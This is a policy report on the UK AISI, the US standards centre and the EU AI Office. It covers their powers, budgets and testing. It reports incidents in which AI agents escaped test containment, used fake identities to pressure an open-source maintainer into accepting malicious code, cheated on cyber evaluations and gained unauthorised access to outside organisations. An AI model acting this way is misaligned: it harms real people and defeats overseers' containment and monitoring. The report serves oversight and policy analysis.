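By then AISI had learned first-hand how hard capable agents are to control. *Incident Report* (2026) describes an experiment it ran in July 2026 to compare a new cyber range with an existing one. AISI tested seven models in 122 runs, inside virtual machines that isolated the agents from its other systems. To measure the models' maximum capability, it gave them open internet access and switched off the developers' cyber classifiers.

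In 10 of the 122 runs, agents took actions on the live internet that went beyond the task and targeted real people or organisations. AISI counted 19 such actions. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two of them, both in one of its 35 runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took the other 17 in nine of its 43 runs, or about one in five. That rate applies only to this experiment, because the public cannot use either model in the form AISI tested.

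In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public open-source project. It created fake identities and used them to pressure the volunteer who had to approve the change, but the volunteer refused. Another agent left public messages offering to cooperate with other agents on the same challenge, and later agents found and used the accounts it had left. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm, but it acknowledged that in several cases harm had been narrowly avoided and that avoiding it had depended on human vigilance.

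The activity began on 25 July, and AISI discovered it on 28 July, when its general security monitoring picked up unusual traffic leaving a test machine. Staff stopped every run within an hour. A system for watching the evaluation as it ran could have caught the behaviour sooner, but they had none.

AISI acknowledged its own part in this. Errors in the set-up had led some agents to treat the task as impossible by permitted means, although others broke the limits even when they had what they needed. AISI had not told the agents not to deceive real people, because this had not seemed necessary for models with alignment training. It had accepted the risk of open internet access with weaker models and did not reconsider quickly enough as the models improved.

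AISI's own research had contained warnings. In April, an agent inside one of its sealed test environments worked out which organisation was running it and identified a member of staff. On 21 July, four days before the first attack, AISI reported that it had found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. The researchers knew that agents looked for ways around the rules, but this experiment still relied on agents following them.

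AISI stopped its highest-risk cyber evaluations after the incident and could not resume most evaluation work until around 1 October, two months later. It reported in *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) that several of its teams had worked on the repairs with help from the National Cyber Security Centre. The teams tightened internet controls, added live monitoring and changed how they design evaluations. This was a large diversion of effort for an organisation with little more than 100 technical staff, and the monitoring will need people and computing power for as long as the tests continue. Tighter controls may also make the tests less realistic, since a human attacker would have access to the whole internet.

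The incident also led to useful research. In September AISI reported that, in simulations, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra carried out similar unsanctioned attacks more often than earlier OpenAI models had. In October AISI published an analysis of why Mythos 5 had behaved as it did. It also planned an independent review by METR so that it would not be alone in assessing its own mistakes.

### The limits of voluntary testing

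Only a new law could give AISI the power to demand models, and members of both Houses have asked ministers about its voluntary role. In October 2025 a peer asked whether the government would give AISI binding regulatory functions. Baroness Lloyd of Effra, answering for the government, described it as a body committed to scientific research (Parallel Parliament's *AI Security Institute* (2025)). In April 2026 Narayan told an MP that regulators should deal with the vast majority of AI systems at the point of use, and that AISI's role was to build an evidence base. In May another MP called voluntary commitments through AISI insufficient. The minister pointed to existing rules at the point of use and to new powers over chatbots, according to Westminster Brief, which publishes records of parliamentary debates.

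These replies do not deal with the main problem, which is that regulation at the point of use can govern how a bank or hospital applies AI but begins only after a developer has built the model. In October 2026 the AI Security Institute wrote that risks were "now emerging earlier, during AI development itself". Its own incident pointed to a similar risk, because the agents targeted real people during a research test, in a set-up that no customer could use.

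There is a reasonable case for keeping the tests voluntary. Companies may share more with a research partner than with an official who can fine them or block a product, and AISI's technical staff are better suited to finding faults than to enforcing rules. But voluntary testing works only while the companies are willing and free to cooperate. The White House's request in September showed that a foreign government could interrupt it even when neither AISI nor the companies had done anything wrong.

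It is also unclear how much AISI sees of how companies develop their models. AISI claims "privileged access to their development approaches", but The New York Times reported that the institute's researchers receive no information about how the top models are trained. These accounts could both be true if companies discuss their methods with AISI but withhold their training data and records. In that case, AISI can establish that a model deceives people in a test but must rely on the developer to trace the behaviour to its training. Burnham's principles, which are not yet binding, would give independent experts a closer view. When Burnham presented them, Liam Byrne, an MP on the committee, pointed out that Anthropic had recently redacted much of the evidence in an outside evaluator's report.

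AISI also keeps much of its own work private, sharing many results only with certain companies and government agencies. Raconteur's undated article *Inside the UK's AI Security Institute* counted 22 models that AISI had evaluated but only two detailed evaluations that it had published. AISI has published more since then, including its reports on Mythos and GPT-5.5, but these still cover only some of the more than 30 advanced models that DSIT says it has tested. AISI has good reason to withhold instructions that would help an attacker, but it could tell the public more about which faults the companies fixed, and how long they took, without revealing how the attacks worked.

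By October 2026 some observers were asking whether the unit needed a different job. Taylor (2026) asked whether it was still fit for purpose as calls for regulation grew, in *The UK's AI Security Institute*, an article for the parliamentary magazine *The House*. Taylor credited AISI with keeping Britain in touch with the United States and China as those countries developed more powerful agents, but described it as "treading a delicate path".

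Cavanaugh and Camilleri argued in November that AISI had been highly effective but could no longer rely on seeing models first. Other public bodies and American nonprofits were competing for its role. Cavanaugh and Camilleri proposed that AISI help build a British AI testing industry by developing Inspect into a common standard and setting requirements for firms that test systems used in critical infrastructure. The national accreditation body could then certify firms that met those requirements. They also wanted AISI to work with ARIA, the government's agency for high-risk research, on ways to verify what AI developers are doing and to trace the actions of AI agents.

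These proposals would make AISI less dependent on early access, and Britain could begin some of them without a foreign company's consent. But they would also require ministers to widen AISI's remit, and Cavanaugh and Camilleri warn against overstretching its technical staff. The two suggest that doing less pre-deployment testing would free up time. That would weaken AISI's influence with ministers, who listen to it in large part because it knows about unreleased models. The Treasury avoided the choice in October by assigning the extra £120 million to both testing and technical standards.

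## The United States: a small centre inside the standards agency

The Biden administration founded the American testing centre in 2023 as the US AI Safety Institute, inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). NIST is the Commerce Department agency that maintains the country's measurement standards and helps industry write voluntary technical ones. Leading AI companies agreed to share details of their models with the new institute, but, like AISI, it could not require them to. Its head works under the director of NIST, who works under the Commerce Secretary, so for most of its existence it has lacked the direct access to the head of government that AISI had through Ian Hogarth and later Jade Leung.

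### Three names in three years

The institute's staff had expected changes since Donald Trump returned to office in January 2025. That May, according to Axios' *AI Safety Institute to be renamed Center for AI Safety and Leadership* (2025), the administration planned to rename the institute but leave most of its responsibilities unchanged. In June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced its new name, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which dropped the word "safety".

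The Commerce Department's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* said that national security had served as a cover for "censorship and regulations". The centre's duties changed less than this language suggests. It would still sign voluntary agreements with developers and test models for risks in cybersecurity, biology and chemical weapons. It would also compare American AI with that of rival countries and look for backdoors, meaning hidden behaviour planted in a model. Another duty was to guard against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology by foreign governments. That duty is hard to reconcile with neutral testing, because the same office has to measure companies' products and defend their commercial interests abroad.

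The centre got its third name in autumn 2026, when CAISI became CAISSI. Trump had ordered the executive branch to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "Super Intelligence", as Open Magazine's *Trump Announces ‘Super Intelligence Force’ to Coordinate US AI Policy* explains. The duties listed on the centre's web page, NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, are almost identical in wording to those of 2025, with "SI" in place of "AI".

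### What a home in NIST provides

NIST specialises in measurement, and AI evaluations are measurements that are easy to get wrong. If a model completes 80 of 100 test tasks drawn at random from a larger class, its success rate on the whole class could plausibly be anywhere from about 72 to 88 per cent. If the testers did not choose the tasks at random, even that range may be wrong. AI 800-3, a report listed among NIST's AI news, argues that evaluators should state which statistical model they use to analyse their results. AI 800-4, also listed there, reviews how organisations monitor AI systems after release. In November 2026 the centre asked for comments on a draft guide to measuring "uplift", or how much more a person can do with AI than without it (NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026)).

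The centre follows the same practices when it assesses models. NIST's *CAISI Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) places Chinese and American models on a common scale, with margins of error. An extra 400 points on this scale means ten times the odds of solving a task, which would raise a 50 per cent chance of success to about 91 per cent. The centre judged GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, to be about as capable overall as OpenAI's GPT-5.2, released in December 2025, and close to Anthropic's Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, on cyber tasks. It also found that GLM-5.2's safeguards allowed help with developing cyber-attacks and blocked fewer sensitive biology questions than those of American models.

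NIST also has a reputation for neutrality. It does not enforce the standards it helps to write, so a company risks little by showing it a model. Senator Ted Budd, a Republican, called the centre's experts "a trusted resource" for America's top AI innovators in a letter his office published in 2026. OpenAI has asked policymakers to give the centre more money and support.

This reputation has helped the centre build partnerships. It has agreed to support the General Services Administration, which buys goods and services for the government, in evaluating AI that federal agencies are considering. It also has a research agreement with OpenMined, a nonprofit, and runs joint tests with AISI. The centre has attracted good people too. *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, published in July 2026 by Transformer, a news site on AI policy, reports that many people consider the centre's technical staff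 among the strongest in Washington. Its head of AI safety is Paul Christiano, who once sat on the advisory board of Britain's Taskforce.

### What NIST cannot provide

Transformer points out that neither the frontier laboratories nor other parts of the federal government have a legal duty to listen to the centre. The Commerce Department assigned it to lead "unclassified" evaluations, so it depends on other agencies for work that involves secret intelligence.

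The centre's weak position became clear when the administration imposed export controls on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models. The Commerce Department, which includes the centre, formally made the decision. The centre seems to have tested one of the models days before the company took it offline, and its director reportedly received a briefing on what the model could do. But Transformer attributes the outcome to a struggle among people the President listens to, including the Treasury Secretary, the White House chief of staff, the former AI czar and several business leaders. The centre also had only a marginal role in the decisions to delay and then approve OpenAI's GPT-5.6.

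Some evidence suggests that the centre finds fewer faults than its British counterpart, AISI, which has a much larger budget and staff. OpenAI's published safety documentation for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's for Mythos and Fable list several vulnerabilities found by AISI and none found by the American centre. This evidence is inconclusive because companies choose what goes into these documents, and the centre may have reported some faults privately.

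### What the centre's budget is

Published figures for the centre's budget differ mostly because they cover different things. For the fiscal year that ended in September 2026, Transformer and the Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank, both put the budget at about $15 million. Congress appropriated $10 million of this. The rest is half of a $10 million loan, spread over two years, from the Technology Modernization Fund, which finances technology projects in federal agencies. The loan was made before the centre was renamed in 2025 and was for a narrower job, mainly building evaluation tools and developing good practice.

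Congress had also given the centre $10 million in each of the two previous years, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. The loan covered only 2025 and 2026, so the centre would have a third less in 2027 if its appropriation stayed the same. The two ways of counting also explain why Transformer says AISI has almost six times as much money as the centre, while the Associated Press says it has about eight times as much.

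The often-quoted figure of $55 million is for all of NIST's AI work. *Unleashing the Golden Age of Science* (2026), a House Science Committee briefing paper for a hearing, gives the exact amount as $56.0 million in fiscal 2026. NIST does much of its AI work outside the centre. Its researchers use machine learning to study materials and plan escape routes from fires. In December 2025 it also announced two AI centres, one for manufacturing and one for protecting infrastructure from cyber-attacks. MITRE, a nonprofit research contractor, was to operate both (MITRE, 2025).

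In April 2026, the administration's budget request for 2027 asked for $73.0 million for NIST's AI work. This would raise the centre's budget by $16 million to $27 million and pay for 34 new AI posts. Of that increase, $5 million was for work that included "research and publishing of evaluations of frontier models". Two months later, the administration reportedly told the centre to stop publishing such evaluations.

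The same request would cut NIST's total budget by more than half, from $1,847 million to $854 million. About two-thirds of the cut comes from removing one-off projects that Congress had added, so the laboratories would lose less than the total suggests. Still, funding for biotechnology measurement would fall by a third. The centre could end up with more money but fewer scientists elsewhere in NIST to help it test for biological risks.

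### How much more the centre might get

By July 2026 the centre's possible budgets ranged from $20 million to $100 million a year.

| Proposal | Amount per year | Status in July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AI Security and Innovation Act | $20 million, 2027 to 2032 | Approved by a House committee |
| IFP's "limited" centre | $26 million | Think-tank estimate |
| Administration's request for 2027 | $27 million | Before Congress |
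| IFP's "equipped" centre | $84 million | Think-tank estimate |
| Draft Great American AI Act | $100 million | Not introduced |

The two bills would only authorise money, and the centre would receive none of it until Congress also passed an appropriation. The House Committee on Appropriations caps what newly introduced bills can authorise, and according to Transformer the cap for the centre was $20 million. The AI Security and Innovation Act therefore authorises $7 million a year less than the White House requested.

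The bill's sponsor, the Republican congressman Jay Obernolte, called the amount "insufficient". Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reports that he proposed raising it to $100 million when the House Science Committee considered the bill on 25 June, then withdrew the amendment. He acknowledged that nobody yet knew exactly how much the centre needed. The committee's chairman also supported a higher figure but did not want it to endanger the bill, which the committee then passed unanimously.

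IFP has made the most detailed estimate of the cost. It listed the jobs that the administration had given the centre, chiefly in its AI Action Plan of July 2025, then talked to evaluation organisations and estimated the staff each job would need. For the equipped version, developing evaluations and standards would cost $24.6 million a year, and running them and monitoring the field $13.7 million. Sharing results and working on international standards would cost $10.2 million, and bringing experts into government $3.5 million, for a subtotal of $52 million. Managers, support staff, overheads, outside contracts and compute bring the total to as much as $84 million.

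The estimate depends mostly on how many staff the centre employs and what they cost. IFP assumes about $350,000 a year for each technical employee, including overheads. It budgets roughly $6 million a year for compute, only 8 per cent of staff and overhead costs. That looks low for a centre that would have to run long agent tests many times, so the true cost could well be higher. The limited version would cover basic tests for the worst risks but leave little capacity for work with industry or other countries. The administration's $27 million request, written before the release of Mythos and GPT-5.5, would pay for roughly this version.

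IFP also suggests ways to find money without waiting for Congress. NIST's leaders could move funds from the agency's main research account, but this would take money from other laboratories in a year when the administration wants to shrink that account. The Commerce Department could instead use a reserve for one-off expenses, but that reserve cannot pay salaries indefinitely.

Support for a larger centre grew over the summer. Michael Kratsios, the President's science adviser, told the House Science Committee on 22 July that the centre "can certainly benefit from more resources". He wanted it to attract talented people for "tours of duty" in government. Obernolte repeated that the centre probably needed close to $100 million. A day earlier OpenAI had disclosed that its agents had attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and Obernolte said this showed how urgent the work was.

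At that point the bill had passed the committee but not the full House. In August, members of Congress asked why the centre's reports had stopped. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law and AI had told Transformer that Congress might act only after "some scary thing happens". In November, the Associated Press still gave the centre's allocation as $10 million a year, so neither the committee's vote nor the Hugging Face attack had yet brought it a larger budget.

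### From a four-day director to a halt on reports

In April 2026 Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, became the centre's director. The White House had Burns removed after four days. Transformer reports that people attributed the removal partly to the administration's hostility towards Anthropic. A recent Anthropic employee would have had a conflict of interest when testing the company's models, but Britain's Taskforce had also recruited from AI companies.

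The next director, Chris Fall, had been advising the deputy commerce secretary and had earlier run the Energy Department's Office of Science. At about the same time, Commerce Secretary Lutnick invited Kratsios and Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, to manage the centre jointly with the Commerce Department, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), which summarises a report by The Information. By spring, White House officials thus had a part in running the centre. In May the department removed a section of its website about the centre's testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI, without giving a reason.

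On 2 June Trump signed an executive order that gave the most sensitive testing to other agencies. The Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency were to develop a classified process for measuring the cyber abilities of advanced models. The NSA's director would decide when to share the results with developers and researchers. A week later the press reported that the administration had told the centre to stop publishing reports on what leading models can do. Hsiao (2026) wrote in *Trump administration reportedly halts public AI capability reports amid national security push* that this had sharpened the debate in Washington over who should test powerful models.

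Security is a reasonable argument for some secrecy, since a detailed account of a model's hacking ability could help an attacker choose which model to use. Budd accepted the need to protect national security but argued against a general halt. In his letter of 26 June, he asked the administration to let the centre publish its research "to the extent possible". He argued that open results help other researchers and that the centre's reports on the Chinese company DeepSeek had warned American businesses about unsafe models. Budd addressed the letter to Cairncross and Kratsios and sent Lutnick a copy, which would make sense if the White House was making the decisions.

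The halt was partial. On 17 July the centre published its assessment of GLM-5.2, with a chart comparing the best Chinese and American models, and that month it tested Kimi K3 with AISI. In October it issued NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), which gives companies ten voluntary practices for handling agents that exceed their instructions during training or testing. They include checking that monitoring systems work, strengthening containment before restarting an agent, and notifying the government. The draft on uplift followed in November. The centre could evidently still publish methods, guidance and findings on Chinese models. The halt mainly affected reports focused on leading American models, where independent information is most useful.

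Fall resigned in July after three months. A department official said that everyone had understood the appointment to be temporary (Bennet, 2026, *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*). Arvind Raman, the director of NIST, took over as acting head. The department expected to name a successor within weeks but still had not done so in early November. NIST's budget is more than a hundred times the centre's, so Raman can give the centre only part of his attention.

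In August, the White House finished a voluntary framework for testing frontier models before their release, but it had not published the framework by September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. The Protect Democracy Project, a nonprofit, sued for documents about the framework and reached an agreement with the administration that month. But the White House later refused to hand over key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. The centre has a role in the framework, but outsiders cannot check how large that role is or what happens when a model does badly.

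### The Super Intelligence Force and the White House

In early October Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force, a task force to coordinate federal AI policy and the government's dealings with industry and public groups. DiMolfetta (2026) reports in *US spy chief tapped as White House AI czar* that Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads it and that it has 120 days to report on AI's risks and opportunities, so the report should appear in early 2027. The NSA now has its own Super Intelligence Security Center. The centre in NIST remains one of the few places in government that has AI expertise and regularly publishes, but it has to compete for influence with several larger and more powerful organisations.

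On 12 October The Information reported that the administration planned to move three senior officials from the centre to the White House, where they would report to Kratsios and Cairncross. A White House official said that problems coordinating with the Commerce Department had shown that the centre's leaders needed to be closer to decisions on AI. On 8 November the Associated Press, in a story carried by ABC News as *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), cited two former government officials who said that the centre's officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office.

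Critics told the Associated Press that this could politicise judgements on cybersecurity and biological weapons, and that the White House might alter or tone down findings to please the technology industry. Caroline Siegel Singh of the Federation of American Scientists argued for leaving such work to nonpartisan experts. Others thought being closer to Trump could bring the centre more prominence and perhaps more money. The White House did not answer specific questions about the centre, but pointed to the new Force and to a report on AI risks that the President had commissioned from his science advisers.

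The administration's explanation is plausible, because the centre was too far from decisions. The Mythos and Fable case showed that good tests did not guarantee that officials would listen to it. Leung's dual role in Britain also suggests that working closely with a head of government does not necessarily spoil research. The critics have a stronger case when the events of 2026 are taken together. The White House removed a director and restricted publication before it asked for closer control, and the centre has no permanent head who could object. There is no public evidence that anyone has changed a test result. But because the reporting line is informal, there are no published rules on who may see, delay or edit the findings, which makes interference harder to detect.

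### Where else the centre could go

The AI Security and Innovation Act would write the centre into law as the Center for AI Security and Innovation. The centre now depends largely on executive decisions, and a future Commerce Secretary could rename it again or wind it down. A law would make this much harder. It might also help with recruitment, since people are more likely to leave a well-paid job for an office they expect to exist in five years. The committee's version also capped the number of "critical technical experts" the centre could hire. Obernolte tried to remove the cap but withdrew that amendment too.

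The law would do less about the problems of 2026. It would not require companies to hand over models, and establishing the centre in law would not alone have kept Burns in the job. Congress could also require the centre to publish its assessments, except for classified details. This would directly address the halt on reports, at little cost.

The centre could gain authority if it were moved out of NIST. It would no longer compete with NIST's laboratories for money, and its head could report directly to the Commerce Secretary. The draft Great American AI Act would make the centre a separate body within the Commerce Department, responsible for licensing private organisations that audit AI models. Frontier laboratories would have to use a licensed auditor but would not have to follow its recommendations. The AI Security and Innovation Act provides only for a study of moving the centre.

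However, the centre would be further from NIST's measurement scientists, and companies might be more guarded with an office that licenses their auditors. The move might not give it much more say. Commerce formally made the decision on Mythos and Fable, but mostly people outside the department shaped it. The department would also still have to promote economic growth, which can conflict with reporting that a successful American product is dangerous.

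Some members of the House Science Committee have considered moving the centre to another department, and Transformer's sources mentioned Energy, War and State. Energy is the strongest candidate because it has supercomputers, an agreement with AI companies to use them, and laboratories whose staff hold security clearances for work on nuclear weapons. The centre could run larger experiments there and combine its tests with secret intelligence. It could get some of these benefits without moving, since its duties already include working with Energy, and IFP expects the two to develop some tests together.

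A move to Energy would not give the centre any power over companies, and publishing might become harder in a department used to classified work. The move could also reduce the centre's influence. Transformer, citing Politico, names seven officials who took part in the first discussions about Mythos, all from the White House, the Treasury or Commerce and none from Energy. The case for moving the centre to State or War is weaker. State has expertise in diplomacy and War in military uses of AI, but War would also be judging models that it might want to buy.

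The White House is a poor permanent home for the centre, although it is closest to the decisions. Kratsios's office has a budget of about $8 million, less than the centre's, so money would still have to come from elsewhere. Unless a law establishes it, the arrangement could also end when Kratsios and Cairncross leave or the President loses interest.

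## The European Union: researchers inside a regulator

The European Commission, the European Union's executive, can order a developer to open a model for testing and fine it for refusing, powers that AISI and the American centre lack. The AI Office, part of the Commission's digital policy department, employs technical staff alongside the officials who enforce the law.

The EU's AI Act of 2024 sets rules for developers of general-purpose models. Developers of the most powerful models, which the Act calls models "with systemic risk", must also assess and reduce the dangers these models pose. These duties have applied since August 2025, but the Commission could not investigate or punish breaches until 2 August 2026, as Soares (2026) explains in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*. It can now evaluate models, restrict their sale in the EU, and fine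 a developer up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

### From a question to a fine

The AI Office normally starts by asking a developer for documents and information. According to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, a developer that ignores the request, or gives an incomplete or misleading answer, can face a fine. The office can evaluate the model if the answers are not enough to judge whether the developer is complying, or to investigate a systemic risk, for example after an alert from its panel of scientific advisers. Before evaluating a model, it must consult the AI Board, which represents the member states.

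To get into the model, the Commission adopts a decision that states what access the developer must give and by when. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) lists what it can ask for:

- use of the model through a software interface, or from inside the company
- the model's weights and source code
- the computers that host the model
- the ability to inspect and change the model's internal state while it is running

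The Commission can ask for all the access that the developer's own employees have. It can set minimum speeds so that a slow connection does not delay the tests, and can make the developer switch off logging of the testers' activity. Britain's Taskforce had to negotiate for access without logging and did not ask for model weights at first.

If the Commission finds a problem, it can tell the developer to comply with the Act, reduce a risk or restrict the model's availability. The developer can offer commitments, which the Commission can make binding. Before imposing a fine, the Commission must send the developer its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a written reply. In urgent cases, if there is a risk of serious damage and initial evidence suggests a breach, it can keep a model off the market before opening formal proceedings.

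The Commission needs a legal reason for each evaluation and can request only access that suits its purpose. A researcher at AISI who notices something odd in a model can investigate it without a legal reason, as long as the company does not object.

### A small team with a growing job

In July 2026 a Commission official told Soares that the AI Office had 145 staff in six teams, including 38 people in AI safety and 34 in regulation and compliance. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) gives a similar figure of 36 for the unit that evaluates models. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, told a member of the European Parliament that the safety unit had over 40 people, most with technical backgrounds, particularly in cybersecurity (Pisonero Hernández, *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*). AISI has more than 100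 technical staff, over twice as many as the European team.

Soares reported that the Commission had only proposed 38 new posts in the office to monitor AI companies, and that these depended on the EU's 2027 budget. A day later, McNeil (2026) wrote prematurely in *Brussels responds to explosion of AI risks with a new team* that the office was adding the 38 people. The Commission has also advertised contract posts in two of the office's units, and Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing* puts the planned number at 40. It is unclear whether the 38 and 40 posts overlap.

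The office has also taken on more work. Under a law that took effect on 27 July 2026, it alone supervises AI systems whose maker also developed the underlying model, according to CADE's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation enters into force*. A chatbot sold by the company that trained its model would be an example. Unless the office can hire quickly, supervising more products will leave its specialists less time to study models.

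### Buying evaluations from outside

It is unclear how much testing the office does itself, but it has planned to buy a lot from contractors. In 2025 the Commission invited bids for technical support worth €9 million, funded by the Digital Europe Programme, an EU fund for digital technology, according to MLex's *Contract for systemic risks under AI Act issued by EU Commission* (2025). If all the contracts last three years, as the first one does, the Commission will spend about €3 million a year. That is small for work on so many risks, though it is not directly comparable with AISI's £66 million a year, which also pays for staff.

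The European Commission's tender notice, *Artificial Intelligence Act: Technical Assistance for AI Safety*, divides the work into six contracts. Five cover particular risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons; cyber-attacks; loss of control; harmful manipulation; and wider harm to society. For each risk, contractors work out with the office how the harm could happen and what level of model ability should cause concern. They then build tests, attack models to find weaknesses, and brief the office regularly on new developments. The sixth covers software and cloud infrastructure for testing AI agents on complex tasks. Through these contracts, the office was buying extra tests and much of the equipment and methods it would need to run its own.

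A group led by FAR.AI, a nonprofit that researches AI safety, won the CBRN contract. Its members include SecureBio, which specialises in biological threats, and SaferAI, which works on risk management (*FAR.AI Selected to Lead EU AI Act CBRN Risk Consortium*, 2026). SecureBio had already won a contract for similar tests from the American centre (SecureBio, 2026). Few organisations can do this work, and governments that hire the same ones save time but may miss the same dangers.

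The Commission's own research service, the Joint Research Centre, has mainly contributed methods. From September 2024 to June 2025 it ran a pool of experts who worked out how to tell whether a model counts as general-purpose and when it might pose a systemic risk (European Commission, 2025). In a later report for the centre, Fernandez Llorca, Eriksson and Gomez (2025) recommended reserving the most rigorous and costly tests for models that pass a set level of ability or that developers intend for high-risk uses. An office with about 40 safety specialists will probably have to limit its most rigorous testing in a similar way.

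The scientific panel has 60 independent experts, most of them academics, who serve two-year terms. They include Yoshua Bengio, who advised Britain's Taskforce. The panel advises on testing methods and can alert the office to a systemic risk. The Commission can also appoint panel members, without an open call, to evaluate a model. Alessandro Abate, an Oxford computer scientist on the panel, is also the office's lead scientific adviser and supports its work on model testing (European Commission, *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*).

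When the Commission hires an outside evaluator, it must consider whether the evaluator has had a contract with any AI developer in the previous 12 months. This safeguard is sensible, but it could count against some of the best candidates, because many evaluators gained their experience working with the companies. The office also expects to use tests that others run and pay for. The EU's code of practice provides for external evaluators, and in June 2026 the office asked experts how independent and well qualified they should be (European Commission, *Call for participants*, 2026).

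### The first requests

The office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, three weeks after its powers took effect. Mätzler says in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that developers of models with systemic risk received extra questions about their duties to manage that risk.

By then, incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic had given the office an obvious subject for its first cases. OpenAI's agents had escaped a test environment and attacked Hugging Face. Ten days after OpenAI disclosed this in July, Anthropic said that its models had gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations during testing. Brando Benifei, who had helped to steer the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the Hugging Face attack from a company blog post, as Gao (2026) reported in the Chinese business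 outlet Yicai. The office's power to demand information is of limited use until it knows that an incident has occurred.

Both companies gave the office documents voluntarily. The office judged the documents insufficient and sent formal requests, according to a Euronews report summarised in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026). Virkkunen did not name the companies, but said in October that the office's requests covered security, external evaluation and how developers monitor the use of their models. The security questions included whether models run in environments they cannot break out of.

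On 4 December Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, which could open that month or slip to January. The Commission said that it had only sent requests for information and was "currently assessing the replies" (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). It has yet to show that it can use the deeper access to models that the law allows.

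### Does the law cover a test that goes wrong?

The AI Act does not apply to research, testing and development on a model before it goes on the market. Some lawyers argue that this exemption puts both incidents outside the Commission's authority, because the agents escaped during tests. Legislators had good reason to include it, because a laboratory has to be able to study a dangerous or unfinished model without meeting all the requirements for a product.

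People familiar with the Commission's plans told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risks during internal research. The exemption does not cover testing "in real world conditions", although that phrase fits a planned trial better than an agent that gets onto the internet against its developer's wishes. The exemption also seems less likely to apply to a model that was already on sale when the developer tested it, since it concerns work done before release. The Commission may therefore need to establish which models were involved and when each went on the market.

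If the lawyers are right, the Commission will also find it hard to demand a model for testing before its release, when AISI's work is most useful. It would have strong powers over released models but would still depend on developers' voluntary cooperation to learn about the next generation. Its powers would largely not cover the risks that AISI says are now emerging during development.

### What enforcement does to access and research

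Some evidence already suggests that legal power can secure cooperation that goodwill cannot. OpenAI and Anthropic gave the office too little when they chose what to send, but both replied once it made formal requests. Virkkunen had told Parliament that answering such requests, and giving access to models where necessary, would become mandatory in August. Before that, the EU had to wait for companies to offer access, and Anthropic offered its Mythos model to the EU's cybersecurity agency only after AISI had tested it.

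There is less evidence that enforcement makes companies more guarded. Mätzler, whose firm represents developers of general-purpose models, describes the office's approach before August as "very cooperative" and contrasts it with the detailed answers the office now expects. But the companies knew throughout that period that the office would soon be able to fine them, so their cooperation was not purely voluntary. A Commission official told Soares that the office still wants a "constructive dialogue" with developers.

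The Commission's rules give companies some reason to be cautious about volunteering information. If the Commission uses volunteered documents in proceedings, whoever supplied them is taken to accept that the company under investigation may get access to them. The Commission can remove business secrets, or show the full documents only to named outside lawyers and experts. Even so, if a developer reports a weakness in a rival's model, the rival's lawyers might read the report, and if it reports a weakness in its own model, it may be giving the Commission evidence for a fine. AISI's red team can send a company a list of faults without raising either worry.

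Enforcement is also slow. AISI reported on Mythos within a week of its announcement, whereas the Commission was still assessing replies about the July incidents more than four months after OpenAI's disclosure. A legal case needs evidence that will survive a challenge, so the delay does not necessarily mean the work is poor. But ministers who need an early warning cannot wait that long.

Political pressure may slow it further. After the Commission announced an €890 million fine on Google under a different law, Donald Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies and threatened that it would pay "a very big price". Researchers and campaigners responded to such pressure with a letter urging the Commission to use its AI powers "with confidence and resolve". SaferAI, one of the office's contractors, helped organise the letter. Its policy lead, Chloé Touzet, told Soares that the first three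 to six months of enforcement would probably set the tone for years.

Touzet also warned against neglecting biological risks and loss of control just because there had been no visible "warning shot". Loss of control has since received plenty of attention. On 9 October the European Commission called a special meeting of its scientific panel on incidents in which developers had lost control of models. That was a reasonable response to serious incidents, but it shows how quickly a case can dominate a regulator's scientific agenda. The outside contracts offer some protection, because the Commission chose their five areas of risk before the incidents, and the work on CBRN weapons is due to continue for three years whatever cases the regulator is handling.

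A regulator also has reason to keep its best research to itself. The tender calls for new tests that are "private to the Commission", so that developers cannot train their models to pass them. AISI, by contrast, gives its evaluation software to anyone who wants it. Secret tests make enforcement fairer, but other researchers cannot use them or check whether they work. The Joint Research Centre, which publishes its reports and does not impose fines, is better placed to do research meant to be shared.

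## Public grants to researchers outside government

Grants usually give researchers more freedom than the European Commission gives its contractors. Grant recipients propose their own projects, stay at a university or nonprofit, and expect to publish the results, while the Commission tells its contractors which tests to build and can keep those tests private. Canada's AI safety institute, the British research agency ARIA and AISI all fund safety research through grants, which range from C$100,000 to about £3.5 million.

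### Canada: small grants through a nonprofit

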